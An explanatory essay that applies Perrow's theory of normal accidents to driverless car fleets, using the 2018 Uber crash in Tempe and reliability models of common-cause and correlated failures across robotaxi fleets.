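# Driverless vehicle fleets: single-car accidents and failures across a whole fleet

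## Perrow's chart of accidents and how a driverless fleet is built

A robotaxi is a car for hire with no driver inside. An automated driving system, made up of sensors, computers and software, does all the driving within set conditions. Companies run robotaxis in fleets, each made up of all of one operator's cars that use the same family of software and the same support services. Ordinary car crashes happen separately. Each harms the few people near it and has no effect on the brakes or the driver of a car in the next street. Crashes may not be so separate among thousands of robotaxis that share software and support staff.

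In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow set out the best-known theory of how a technology's structure shapes its accidents. The book appeared five years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

### System accidents and component failures

The theory starts from the premise that any part of a system can fail, including its design, its procedures and the people who run it. Perrow writes in the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* that engineers know this and add spare equipment, buffers and alarms. Occasionally, two or more failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way that no designer or operator foresaw, and together they defeat these safeguards. If the parts also depend closely on one another, the failure spreads through the system before anyone understands it. Perrow calls this a system accident, or "normal accident".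 Such accidents are rare, but they are normal in the sense that the system's structure makes them inevitable, however hard people try to prevent them.

Component failure accidents, in which harm follows foreseeably from one or more failed parts, are far more common than system accidents. According to a summary of *Normal Accidents* on the website Psych Safety, the two kinds differ in whether the designers anticipated the interaction between the failures. The number of failures does not distinguish them. Perrow adds that in the purest system accidents nobody did anything seriously wrong, whereas component failure accidents are preventable and often stem from pressure to produce more or faster.

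Three Mile Island is the model case, and Piccard (2011) describes the sequence in a *Book Review* of Perrow's work. A leak of perhaps a cup of water probably caused a false signal that stopped two pumps in the secondary cooling system. Emergency pumps started, but their valves had been closed since maintenance two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that could have shown this. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened, as it should, but then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators had no direct sign that it was still open. All four failures came within thirteen seconds. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes, and over half of the reactor core melted. Three of the four failures had happened before, according to Perrow, and the staff could easily have handled any one alone.

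### Complexity and coupling

Perrow sorts technologies along two dimensions and lists the characteristics of each. Interactive complexity means parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can readily see. The opposite is a linear system, in which one step leads visibly to the next. Tight coupling means there is little slack, so trouble in one part quickly causes trouble in another. In a loosely coupled system, delays, substitutes and spare capacity let people contain the trouble.

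| Complex interactions | Linear interactions |
|---|---|
| Parts close together | Parts spread out |
| Common-mode connections | Dedicated connections |
| Interconnected subsystems | Separate subsystems |
| Few possible substitutions | Easy substitutions |
| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| Many controls that interact | Separate controls, each with one purpose |
| Indirect information | Direct information |
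| Limited understanding of the process | Extensive understanding |

| Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|
| No delay possible | Delay possible |
| Fixed order of steps | Order can change |
| One method of reaching the goal | Alternative methods |
| Little slack in supplies, equipment or staff | Slack available |
| Buffers and backups only where designers put them | Buffers and backups also turn up by luck |
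| Few substitutes, all planned in advance | Improvised substitutes |

The second entry under complexity, the common-mode connection, matters most for driverless fleets. A common-mode connection is a part that serves several others, so its failure affects all of them. Perrow counts it as a mark of complexity, not of coupling. Two cars that run the same faulty software therefore have a common-mode connection because the software can cause both to fail, even if a failure in one cannot spread to the other.

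The last two rows of the second table show why coupling matters so much after a failure. Piccard notes that a tightly coupled system can survive a failure, provided its designers anticipated and prepared for it. In a loosely coupled system, people can often cope by improvising.

Perrow's chart plots interactions, from linear to complex, against coupling, from loose to tight. A nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled, the combination in which system accidents threaten. A dam is tightly coupled but linear. When part of a dam gives way, engineers can understand the failure even if they cannot stop it, and the result is a component failure accident. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can fill in for an absent one and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision. The post office is linear and loosely coupled.

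A system's position on the chart can change. Perrow observes that air traffic control became less tightly coupled once rules on separation and narrow flight lanes became technically feasible. The jet engine is more linear than the piston engine it replaced. Safety equipment can make a system more complex, since each added safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest. In its description of the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, Princeton University Press gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

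Systems in the complex and tightly coupled quadrant are also hard to organise. Tightly coupled systems need central control, because events move fast and only those at the top of the organisation can see the whole system. But complex systems need local control, because only the people close to the equipment can make sense of small failures that combine in strange ways. Perrow found no clear solution short of massive redesign, and thought that managers of risky systems usually favoured central control.

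### Catastrophic potential and the three remedies

The chart shows how prone a technology is to system accidents. Perrow uses a separate term, catastrophic potential, for how many people one accident could kill or injure. The typical threshold for a catastrophe is hundreds of deaths at once or the contamination of large areas of land. The 1984 book counted more than 100 passenger deaths as a catastrophe.

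A catastrophe is not always a system accident. The 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, the worst industrial accident on record, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people by the estimates Perrow cites. He does not class it as a system accident because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. Several system accidents at other chemical plants, and in aircraft and ships, caused deaths and damage without becoming catastrophes. Many conditions have to coincide for a catastrophe to happen. The US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had Bhopal's catastrophic potential, but each time the right wind, a nearby population or some other condition was missing.

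Perrow offers three remedies for systems with extensive catastrophic potential: abandon them, scale them back sharply, or redesign them completely so that their interactions are more linear and their coupling looser. Other safety researchers disagree. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper from MIT, credits Perrow with identifying the dangerous characteristics but calls his conclusion that such systems should not exist "overly pessimistic".

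Perrow's chart does not include cars. Its "Motor vehicles" entry, in the linear and loosely coupled corner beside the post office, is listed under single-goal agencies and refers to the government office that licenses drivers and registers cars.

Roads do come up in the book's closing chapter on policy, where Perrow weighs each technology's catastrophic potential against the cost of doing without it. He sorts technologies into those that society should abandon, restrict, or tolerate and improve. He would abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and restrict some marine transport and DNA research. Piccard lists "highway safety" in the third group, along with chemical plants, air traffic control and mining. Perrow puts technologies in that group because their risks are low or the alternatives costly, and because modest efforts could make them safer. He was judging the roads of 1984, where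 each car had its own human driver.

### The parts of a driverless fleet

Each robotaxi carries its own automated driving system. Cameras, and on most models also radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), feed a computer that identifies nearby people and objects, predicts how they will move and chooses a path, many times a second. This system has several of Perrow's marks of complexity. The computer has only indirect information about what a pedestrian intends, and engineers have a limited understanding of why a trained neural network classifies an object as it does. The parts inside the car are also tightly coupled, because a car at speed cannot wait while somebody investigates a problem.

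The other parts of the fleet are mostly outside the car. Many cars run the same software release, which is the version of the driving software that an operator has approved for use. Operators also develop and train that software centrally. Baidu, the Chinese company that owns the robotaxi service Apollo Go, uses one simulator, Apollo World, to train a fleet for deployment around the world, as Reuters reported in *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). A mistake in the simulated traffic could therefore affect cars on different continents.

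An over-the-air update sends new software to the cars by wireless connection, so the operator does not have to call every car into a workshop. Updates can fix defects, but they can also introduce new ones. The cars also use digital maps of their service area and cloud services, which run on computers in distant data centres and assign rides, plan routes and report closed roads. A car can usually keep driving for a while without some of these services, though how long and how well depends on the design.

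In remote assistance, people at a distance answer queries from a stuck car or suggest a path, usually without steering it. One worker can serve many cars because most cars need no help at any given moment. The system has slack as long as requests arrive at scattered times. Larger fleets will need more remote staff, and *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) lists remote operators among the things Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, needs to expand.

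If a car cannot continue, it should reach a minimal risk condition, meaning a safe stopped state. It may pull over to the kerb or halt in its lane, depending on the situation. In Perrow's terms, this is a buffer that the designers planned, and its value depends on where the car stops and how soon someone can move it.

The operator's permit legally connects the cars in a fleet. Authorities decide whether a company may run cars without a person inside, on which roads, whether it may charge fares and how many cars it may add, which limits what a fleet can earn in each city, according to *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. A single decision can also idle working cars. After a number of Apollo Go cars stopped abnormally in Wuhan in March 2026, the service temporarily suspended paid rides across the city, and other robotaxi companies slowed their expansion while regulators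 had the industry inspect itself.

### Fleet sizes in late 2026

Waymo had about 4,000 cars on 19 October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, DiMauro (2026) reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. Stumpf gives an intermediate goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026. The company does not publish exact figures for each city, but Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg estimates from around the start of September of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix and far fewer in most other cities. These local figures matter because only the cars in a city can jam its streets.

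Tesla's numbers are harder to interpret. On 17 November 2026 the Texas register of driverless vehicles listed 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymos, according to *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. A registered car may not yet be carrying passengers. Hale (2026) found in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* that by the end of that month the register listed 1,107 Cybercabs, Tesla's two-seat model designed for driverless use, but riders had logged sightings of only 518. The number of Cybercabs in service is probably between the two, since riders will not have seen every car.

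Baidu reports how far Apollo Go's cars drive and how many cities they serve, but not how many cars it has. According to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), the service had reached 30 cities by October 2026, and its cars covered about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter, or roughly 370,000 kilometres a day. If an average car drove 250 kilometres a day, the fleet would have about 1,500 cars, but that daily distance is an assumption and the true figure could differ a good deal. No reliable current total is available for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

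### The car or the fleet

Where driverless cars belong on the chart depends on what counts as the system. Perrow recommends the theory for single systems with fixed, tight internal connections, which may be only loosely coupled to other systems. For example, many computers failed when the date changed to 2000, but one failed cash machine or traffic light did not set off the next, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. By that reasoning, each robotaxi could be one system, complex and tightly coupled inside but loosely coupled to the cars around it.

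Yet Perrow's single systems are not all machines. Besides the nuclear plant and the airplane, the examples include part of the world's financial transactions, and feedlots together with the ways farmers feed livestock, so cattle on separate farms can belong to one system. Aircraft and airways, the network of routes and controllers through which aircraft fly, are separate entries in different places on the chart. A robotaxi likewise belongs to a larger system that includes the software release, the cloud services, the remote staff and the permit. This leaves open whether the car or the fleet is the system that belongs on Perrow's chart.

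## One car, one crash: the Uber death in Tempe, 2018

There is a case for treating each driverless car as a separate system, even though the car is complex inside and small errors there can combine to cause a crash. Other people on the road have slack, because they can brake, steer round a badly behaved car or wait for it to move. A wreck also leaves the next driverless car's sensors and brakes working. If all this holds, a crash harms only the people close to it, however complex the car is, and driverless cars have little catastrophic potential in Perrow's sense.

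The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 is an unusually well-documented case for testing the argument. A test car hit Herzberg, 49, at 9:58 pm as she was pushing a bicycle across a wide road. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, describes hers as the first pedestrian death involving an autonomous vehicle.

The car, a Volvo XC90, belonged to the Advanced Technologies Group of the ride-hailing company Uber, which had installed its own automated driving system. It carried no passengers and had an employee in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency, so it was not a robotaxi. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System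 and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what happened, in places to the tenth of a second.

### How the software lost track of a pedestrian

Uber's system used one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. When these sensors detected an object, the software classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path from its tracking history, meaning the places where the sensors had already detected it, and from a goal that depended on its class. For example, the software generally gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

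Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the tracking history, so it had no past movement to show where the object was heading. It assigned no goal to objects in the class "other", so it assumed that they would stay where they were. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk also had no goal, but the software could still predict that they would cross the road, though only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians while it measured their movement.

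Herzberg was crossing the road where there was no crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB recorded the last seconds before the crash as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
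| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer round her on the right |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised; braking suppressed |
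| 0.2 | 40 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm sounds; plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel |

The car slowed slightly before the emergency because it was preparing to turn right at the next junction, not because of Herzberg.

Whenever the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it went back to predicting that she would stay still. If the classification then stayed the same for long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, as a car or a bicycle would. Neither prediction put her in the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to pass to the right of her, but 0.3 seconds later she was fully in the way and the plan no longer worked.

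Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if it required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), or braking that built up faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. Uber told investigators that the delay was meant to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

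If the danger remained after the one-second wait, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make an impact less severe. With 0.2 seconds left, a collision was certain, so the car only sounded the alarm.

The car's braking could also increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its permitted maximum of 7 metres per second squared. Only 1.2 seconds remained when the car detected the emergency. Even without the one-second delay, braking within these limits would have slowed it by only about 8 mph in that time. The lost tracking history therefore probably mattered more than the delay, because it took up more than four of the 5.6 seconds in which the car could have responded.

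### The missing safeguards

Volvo builds the XC90 with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between two sets of braking commands. The conflict illustrates Perrow's point about safety equipment. Uber avoided it by turning off Volvo's equipment, which the NTSB concluded Uber's own system did not fully replace.

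Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact. The car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It could miss her without stopping completely, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. Macrae cites a police calculation that, in the real crash, she needed to walk only another 2.1 feet (64 centimetres). The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, found much the same on a test track with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

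The car also had only one operator. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had used two, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then installed a tablet that made recording simpler and gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. This let the company run more test cars, but it left nobody else in the car to notice a hazard or see that the operator had stopped paying attention.

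The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

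The investigators called this long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. This tendency grows stronger as the machine becomes more reliable. The operator had completed the same test route 73 times with the automated system engaged.

Uber could have noticed the problem, because a camera in the car recorded the operator. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked recordings of the operator involved in the crash. Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

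### Coupling inside the car and between cars

The Tempe crash supports the claim that a driverless car is internally complex. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The trouble came from how working parts interacted. When the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the history of her movement. Without that history, it predicted her path wrongly, and so the prediction did not cause the car to slow down.

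The parts were also tightly coupled. Once the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds remained, too little for anyone outside the car to help. Much of this tight coupling came from Uber's design choices, since the sensors had detected Herzberg about 107 metres away. The car left a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, and a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped short of her.

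The crash gives less support to the claim that other road users have slack. Herzberg could have seen the headlights from the moment the car detected her, and there is no sign that she tried to avoid the car. Tests found methamphetamine in her blood, which may have impaired her perception or judgement. A safety argument that relies on other people getting out of the way has to allow for people who are impaired, very young or looking elsewhere. Even an alert person has almost no slack when directly in front of a car travelling at 43 mph.

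Uber's records listed 37 crashes and incidents before the Tempe crash, between September 2016 and March 2018, in which its test cars were driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car, 25 times from behind. An Uber car hit something in only two. In one, it hit a bent post in a bicycle lane, and in the other, the operator hit a parked car while swerving away from an oncoming vehicle. In the remaining two incidents, a pedestrian damaged a stationary Uber car.

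These figures do not prove that other drivers were at fault. Discussing a similar pattern of rear-end accidents among Google's test cars, Elish (2019) suggests in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a car driving more cautiously than others expect may mislead the drivers behind it, so that both sides help cause the collision. The Uber figures cannot show whether this happened, because the NTSB does not compare them with figures for human drivers on the same roads. Still, the NTSB describes separate collisions, none of which set off a series of others.

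The best-supported claim is that a wreck leaves the next driverless car unharmed. Uber kept 40 test cars in Tempe and also tested in Scottsdale, San Francisco, Pittsburgh and Toronto. The collision on Mill Avenue didn't impair any of the other cars. They stopped the next day only because Uber's managers suspended testing on public roads at every site as a precaution. A week later, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test in the state. One crash could stop the other cars because they were under the control of the same company and, in Arizona, the same state government, and in this case that shared control protected the public.

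### Whether Tempe was a system accident

In Perrow's purest form of system accident, nobody does anything seriously wrong, but the NTSB found many faults in Tempe. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also cited Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It said Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did also contributed.

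Uber's test unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. The company required operators to take drug tests, but it never tested the operator in the crash, even afterwards. The NTSB does not think that drugs impaired her, but it cites the lapse as a sign of how the company treated its own rules.

Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber's training prepared them for it. The software still did not include jaywalking as a possible goal for pedestrians. On this evidence, the Tempe crash looks like a component failure accident, in which software with a known limitation encountered a known hazard while the person responsible for catching the error was looking at a phone.

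On the opposite reading, Uber had a sensible reason for each choice. It suppressed sudden braking because its software raised false alarms, and other drivers had already run into the back of its cars 25 times. It turned off Volvo's brakes because the two systems might have sent conflicting commands. It removed the second operator after the tablet had made the work easier. But each choice left more for the remaining operator to do. As a result, the car's software waited a second for the operator to act but gave no alert that it was waiting.

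Macrae develops this reading from 48 official, company and press reports, and applies Perrow's ideas of complexity and coupling. Macrae calls the suppression of braking a "disruption amplifier", because it allowed a small disturbance to grow into a critical one, and calls the chain from misclassification to a missing path prediction to disabled emergency braking a "failure cascade". Macrae also links the software to the company's goals. Uber's leaders wanted to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018 and to build up test miles, and both aims seem to have encouraged the move to one operator and the preference for a smooth ride. According to one press report, Uber disabled emergency braking a few days after it set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride.

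Some of this rests on journalists' sources inside Uber and is less certain than the data from the car. Macrae also calls the framework provisional, since it comes from a single case. The analysis is also hard to use as evidence that Tempe was a system accident, because it describes plenty of the production pressure that Perrow links to component failure accidents. Although it shows that the failures interacted, it does little to show that the people involved were blameless.

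Elish challenges the blame placed on the operator. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, the nearest human in a "moral crumple zone" absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish's first example is Three Mile Island, where newspapers blamed the plant's operators for human error even though the instruments were misleading. After the Tempe crash, news coverage soon turned to the operator, and the city's police chief told a newspaper that Uber was probably not at fault.

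Elish wrote before the final NTSB report and relied on the NTSB's preliminary findings. The final report partly supports the concern, since it still lists the operator first among the causes, but it also covers Uber's failings at length. The comparison with Three Mile Island is also limited, because the plant's operators were trying to understand what was happening, while the operator in Tempe was breaking a clear rule by watching television. Responsibility for the crash extends well beyond her, but she had enough control that she could probably have prevented it.

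On balance, Tempe is closer to a component failure accident than to a system accident. The interactions in the software were obscure, but Uber could have protected people without understanding those interactions. It could have kept a second operator, checked the recordings regularly and solved the radar problem that kept Volvo's automatic braking switched off. These measures were feasible, since Uber took all three, in some form, within nine months of the crash.

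### The same software in the rest of the fleet

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, one of the technical studies for the investigation, states in a footnote that the rest of Uber's XC90 fleet was running the same system at the time of the fatal crash. Any of those cars would therefore have discarded a pedestrian's tracking history when the classification changed, and would have suppressed emergency braking for a second.

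Uber's cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the crash. A shared flaw can therefore go a long time without killing anyone. This one probably became fatal only because several conditions occurred at once: a person crossing away from a crosswalk, software that kept changing how it classified that person, and an operator who was looking down. A larger fleet would encounter such combinations more often, even if every car drove as well as the one in Tempe.

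Macrae identifies a form of tight coupling that the argument about separate cars leaves out, between weaknesses in Uber's code and the behaviour of its cars on the street. Uber could send new software onto public roads without first putting it through a defined set of track tests or holding it to formal safety requirements. The cars could be loosely coupled to one another and still depend closely on the same developers.

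The connection can also carry improvements. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how Tesla used data from its customers' cars to upgrade the cars' driver-assistance software, a process called "fleet learning". Uber could also fix the flaw in its whole fleet by rewriting the software.

The new version kept an object's tracking history when its class changed, and it allowed for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. It no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and it braked hard even when this could only reduce the force of a collision. Uber also let braking build up four times as fast. When the company simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the simulated car classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres, started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact and did not hit her.

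Uber ran that simulation itself, on a crash whose details it already knew, so the result shows that the company had fixed this failure but is weaker evidence about others. Uber also told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased after it stopped suppressing braking. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so this does not show whether false alarms would have increased at the 45 mph it had allowed in Tempe.

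Uber also put two employees in each test car again and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. It created a separate safety department and changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

Uber closed its Tempe operation in May 2018 and resumed testing on public roads that December, on a one-mile loop near its offices in Pittsburgh. Its public-road tests were still limited to that loop when the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019. Uber expected to have a full safety management system in place by 2024, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer of automated driving systems.

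## What it means for cars to fail together

In March 2018, every car in Uber's XC90 fleet ran the software that mispredicted Elaine Herzberg's path. The cars shared this defect but did not fail together, because only one of them struck a pedestrian. Whether a fleet is more dangerous than its cars considered individually depends on how the cars are connected, and they can be connected in several different ways.

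Reliability engineers, who study how equipment fails, define dependence between failures in terms of probability. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of teaching slides, Rausand and Lundteigen call two items dependent if the failure of one changes the probability that the other has failed too. If the probability rises, the dependence is positive, and the two items fail together more often than they would by chance, which is correlated failure. The definition doesn't specify the cause of the dependence, and at least four relations between robotaxis could produce it.

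### Four relations between cars

Cars fail together most directly when one car's failure causes another's. Suppose a robotaxi's computer crashes and the car stops in a single-lane tunnel. The robotaxi behind it works properly but can't pass or reverse, so it stops too, as do the eleven cars behind it. Engineers call this a cascading failure, and in this case a second lane would have prevented it.

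In a common-cause failure, several cars fail from the same cause without affecting one another. For example, a software release might mistake a new kind of reflective roadworks sign for a red light. Cars in three districts would then stop in front of these signs, even with no car within a mile of the next. The cause can also be outside the cars, as when thick fog blinds the sensors of two hundred working cars.

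Rausand and Lundteigen divide a shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the basic fault, here the software's error about the sign. The coupling factor is whatever exposes several items to that fault, here the software release the cars share. Their examples of coupling factors include shared software, operating staff, procedures and location, and a robotaxi fleet in one city can have all four.

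Cars can also compete for a limited service. Say a depot has 40 chargers for 300 cars, which is enough when the cars return at different times. On a freezing evening the batteries run down early, 90 cars arrive within an hour, and some go flat in the queue outside. No car or charger is defective, but each arrival lengthens the wait for the cars behind it. Remote assistance can run short in the same way.

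Finally, one command or permit can govern all the cars. If a regulator suspended an operator's permit, 400 working cars might return to their depots. None of them would have failed, and the order may be wise, as it was when Uber's managers halted testing after the Tempe crash. But a mistaken or badly carried out order can be dangerous. An order to stop immediately, for example, could leave cars standing on a railway crossing.

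One incident can involve all four relations. A wrong map might stop fifty cars, which block thirty others. The stranded cars then wait for the few tow trucks, and the operator orders the rest of the fleet off the road. A count of stopped cars would not show how many had stopped for each reason, but the fix depends on the reason. A corrected map would have kept the first fifty moving, while more tow trucks would only have cleared them sooner.

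### Repeated and simultaneous failure

A shared defect can cause repeated failure, meaning separate accidents at different times and places. In a simultaneous failure, many cars fail within the same minutes or hours. If sixty cars of one fleet each hit a post over a year, ambulance crews can deal with each crash as it happens, and engineers who notice the pattern after the fourth can prevent most of the rest. If sixty cars stop across a city at half past five on a Friday, all of them need help at once, and nobody has time to learn from the first few.

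Repeated failure may still injure more people in total. Perrow's concept of catastrophic potential does not cover this total, because it applies to one accident at a time. For example, a defect that kills one person a month for two years has low catastrophic potential, even though it is a grave fault.

Engineers disagree about how close together in time failures must occur to count as common-cause. Rausand and Lundteigen note that there is still no accepted definition after almost five decades of analysis. A 2004 nuclear industry definition requires the failed states to exist at the same time or within a short interval, while NASA's 2002 guide allows any time during a system's mission. Smith and Watson (1980), whose definition Rausand and Lundteigen call perhaps the most comprehensive, require the failures to fall within a defined critical period, such as the time an aircraft spends in the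 air, and expressly exclude cascades.

Unlike a flight, a fleet's operation has no fixed end, so its critical period has to be based on the harm in question. For blocked streets, the period is roughly the time needed to clear a stopped car, perhaps half an hour. For a defect that injures people, it is the time the company takes to notice and repair the defect, which could be months.

Most software defects probably cause repeated failures rather than simultaneous ones, because a defect has no effect until a car meets the conditions that trigger it, and cars meet those conditions at different times. Cars fail simultaneously only if they share a defect and something triggers it in all of them at once, which a storm, an outage, a faulty update or a particular date could do.

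Even a single car's failures can cluster. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, note that a sudden change in driving conditions could cause an autonomous vehicle to make several mistakes in a row. A first failure can also corrupt the software's internal state, which makes the next failure more likely. If driving conditions change across a whole city, all the cars there could make a series of mistakes.

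Clustering also affects what a safety record can prove. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, describe the usual statistical model for driverless cars, which treats miles as independent and gives each the same probability of a crash. They consider it an acceptable approximation in many practical cases but warn that it may not hold. A million miles that a thousand cars drive in one dry month are weak evidence of how the fleet will perform on the first icy morning. Salako and Zhao found that assuming independence can make an assessor too confident, although in some situations the resulting safety claim is still conservative enough.

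### How correlation changes a fleet's worst hours

If each of the N cars in a fleet fails in a given hour with probability p, the expected number of failures in that hour is Np. Each car counts as 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not, so its expected count is p, and these expected counts add up to Np whether or not the failures are correlated.

Correlation does change the variance, which measures how far the hourly total strays from its average. One car's score has variance p(1 − p), and the N cars together contribute Np(1 − p). Each pair of cars adds a further amount that depends on r, the correlation between their scores. If r is 0, the two cars are uncorrelated, and if r is 1, they always fail together. Counting both orders there are N(N − 1) pairs, and each adds rp(1 − p). The total is therefore:

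variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

Let N be 1,000 and p be 0.001, so that on average one car fails per hour, whatever the value of r. If the cars are independent, the variance is 0.999 and the standard deviation, its square root, is about 1. If r is 0.1, the expression in square brackets becomes 100.9 and the standard deviation rises to about 10.

If the correlation is 0.1, then once one car has failed, the chance that any other given car fails in the same hour is about 10%, instead of 0.1%. Weaker correlations matter too. At a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the number of failures per hour is already 3.3.

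The difference grows with fleet size. The last row below uses the same invented values of p and r for 20,000 cars, Waymo's target for 2027.

| Cars | Average failures per hour | Standard deviation, independent cars | Standard deviation, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 4.5 | 200 |

If cars fail independently, the total becomes more predictable relative to its average as the fleet grows. The standard deviation is as large as the average at 1,000 cars and less than a quarter of it at 20,000. The standard deviation for correlated cars stays at ten times the average, whatever the fleet's size.

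Economists have found the same pattern in a model of the financial system. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) consider many AI agents that share one underlying model, and find that adding more agents does not dilute the risk of a fault in that shared model. They distinguish this common exposure from contagion, in which trouble passes from agent to agent. Cutting the links between agents limits contagion but does not change the common exposure. The paper is theoretical and its numbers are illustrative, so it gives no estimate for cars, but its distinction also applies to them, with the misread sign as a common exposure and the blocked tunnel as contagion.

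### The beta-factor model

To calculate r, an engineer would need many records of cars failing together, and such events are rare. The commonest shortcut across industries is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits a part's failure rate, λ, in two:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The first term covers failures that affect only one part. The second covers common-cause failures, and β is their share of the total. If β is 0.1, one failure in ten comes from a shared cause.

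Engineers devised the model for backup equipment. Suppose a plant has two safety valves, either of which can stop a leak, and inspectors test both at a fixed interval τ. Rausand and Lundteigen give the average probability that neither valve works when the plant needs one:

[(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2

If λτ is 0.02, a valve has about a 2% chance of failing between tests. With no common causes, both valves are out of action on about one in 7,500 demands, but when β is 0.1, this rises to about one in 900. Nearly all of that risk comes from the second term, which a third valve would not reduce.

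In the fleet of 1,000 cars, a β of 0.1 means that a shared cause stops all of them together with probability 0.0001 in any hour, or about once in fourteen months of continuous running. In the remaining hours, an average of 0.9 cars per hour fail separately. The correlation between any two cars' failures is almost exactly 0.1. If the cars failed independently, ten or more would fail in the same hour about once in a thousand years.

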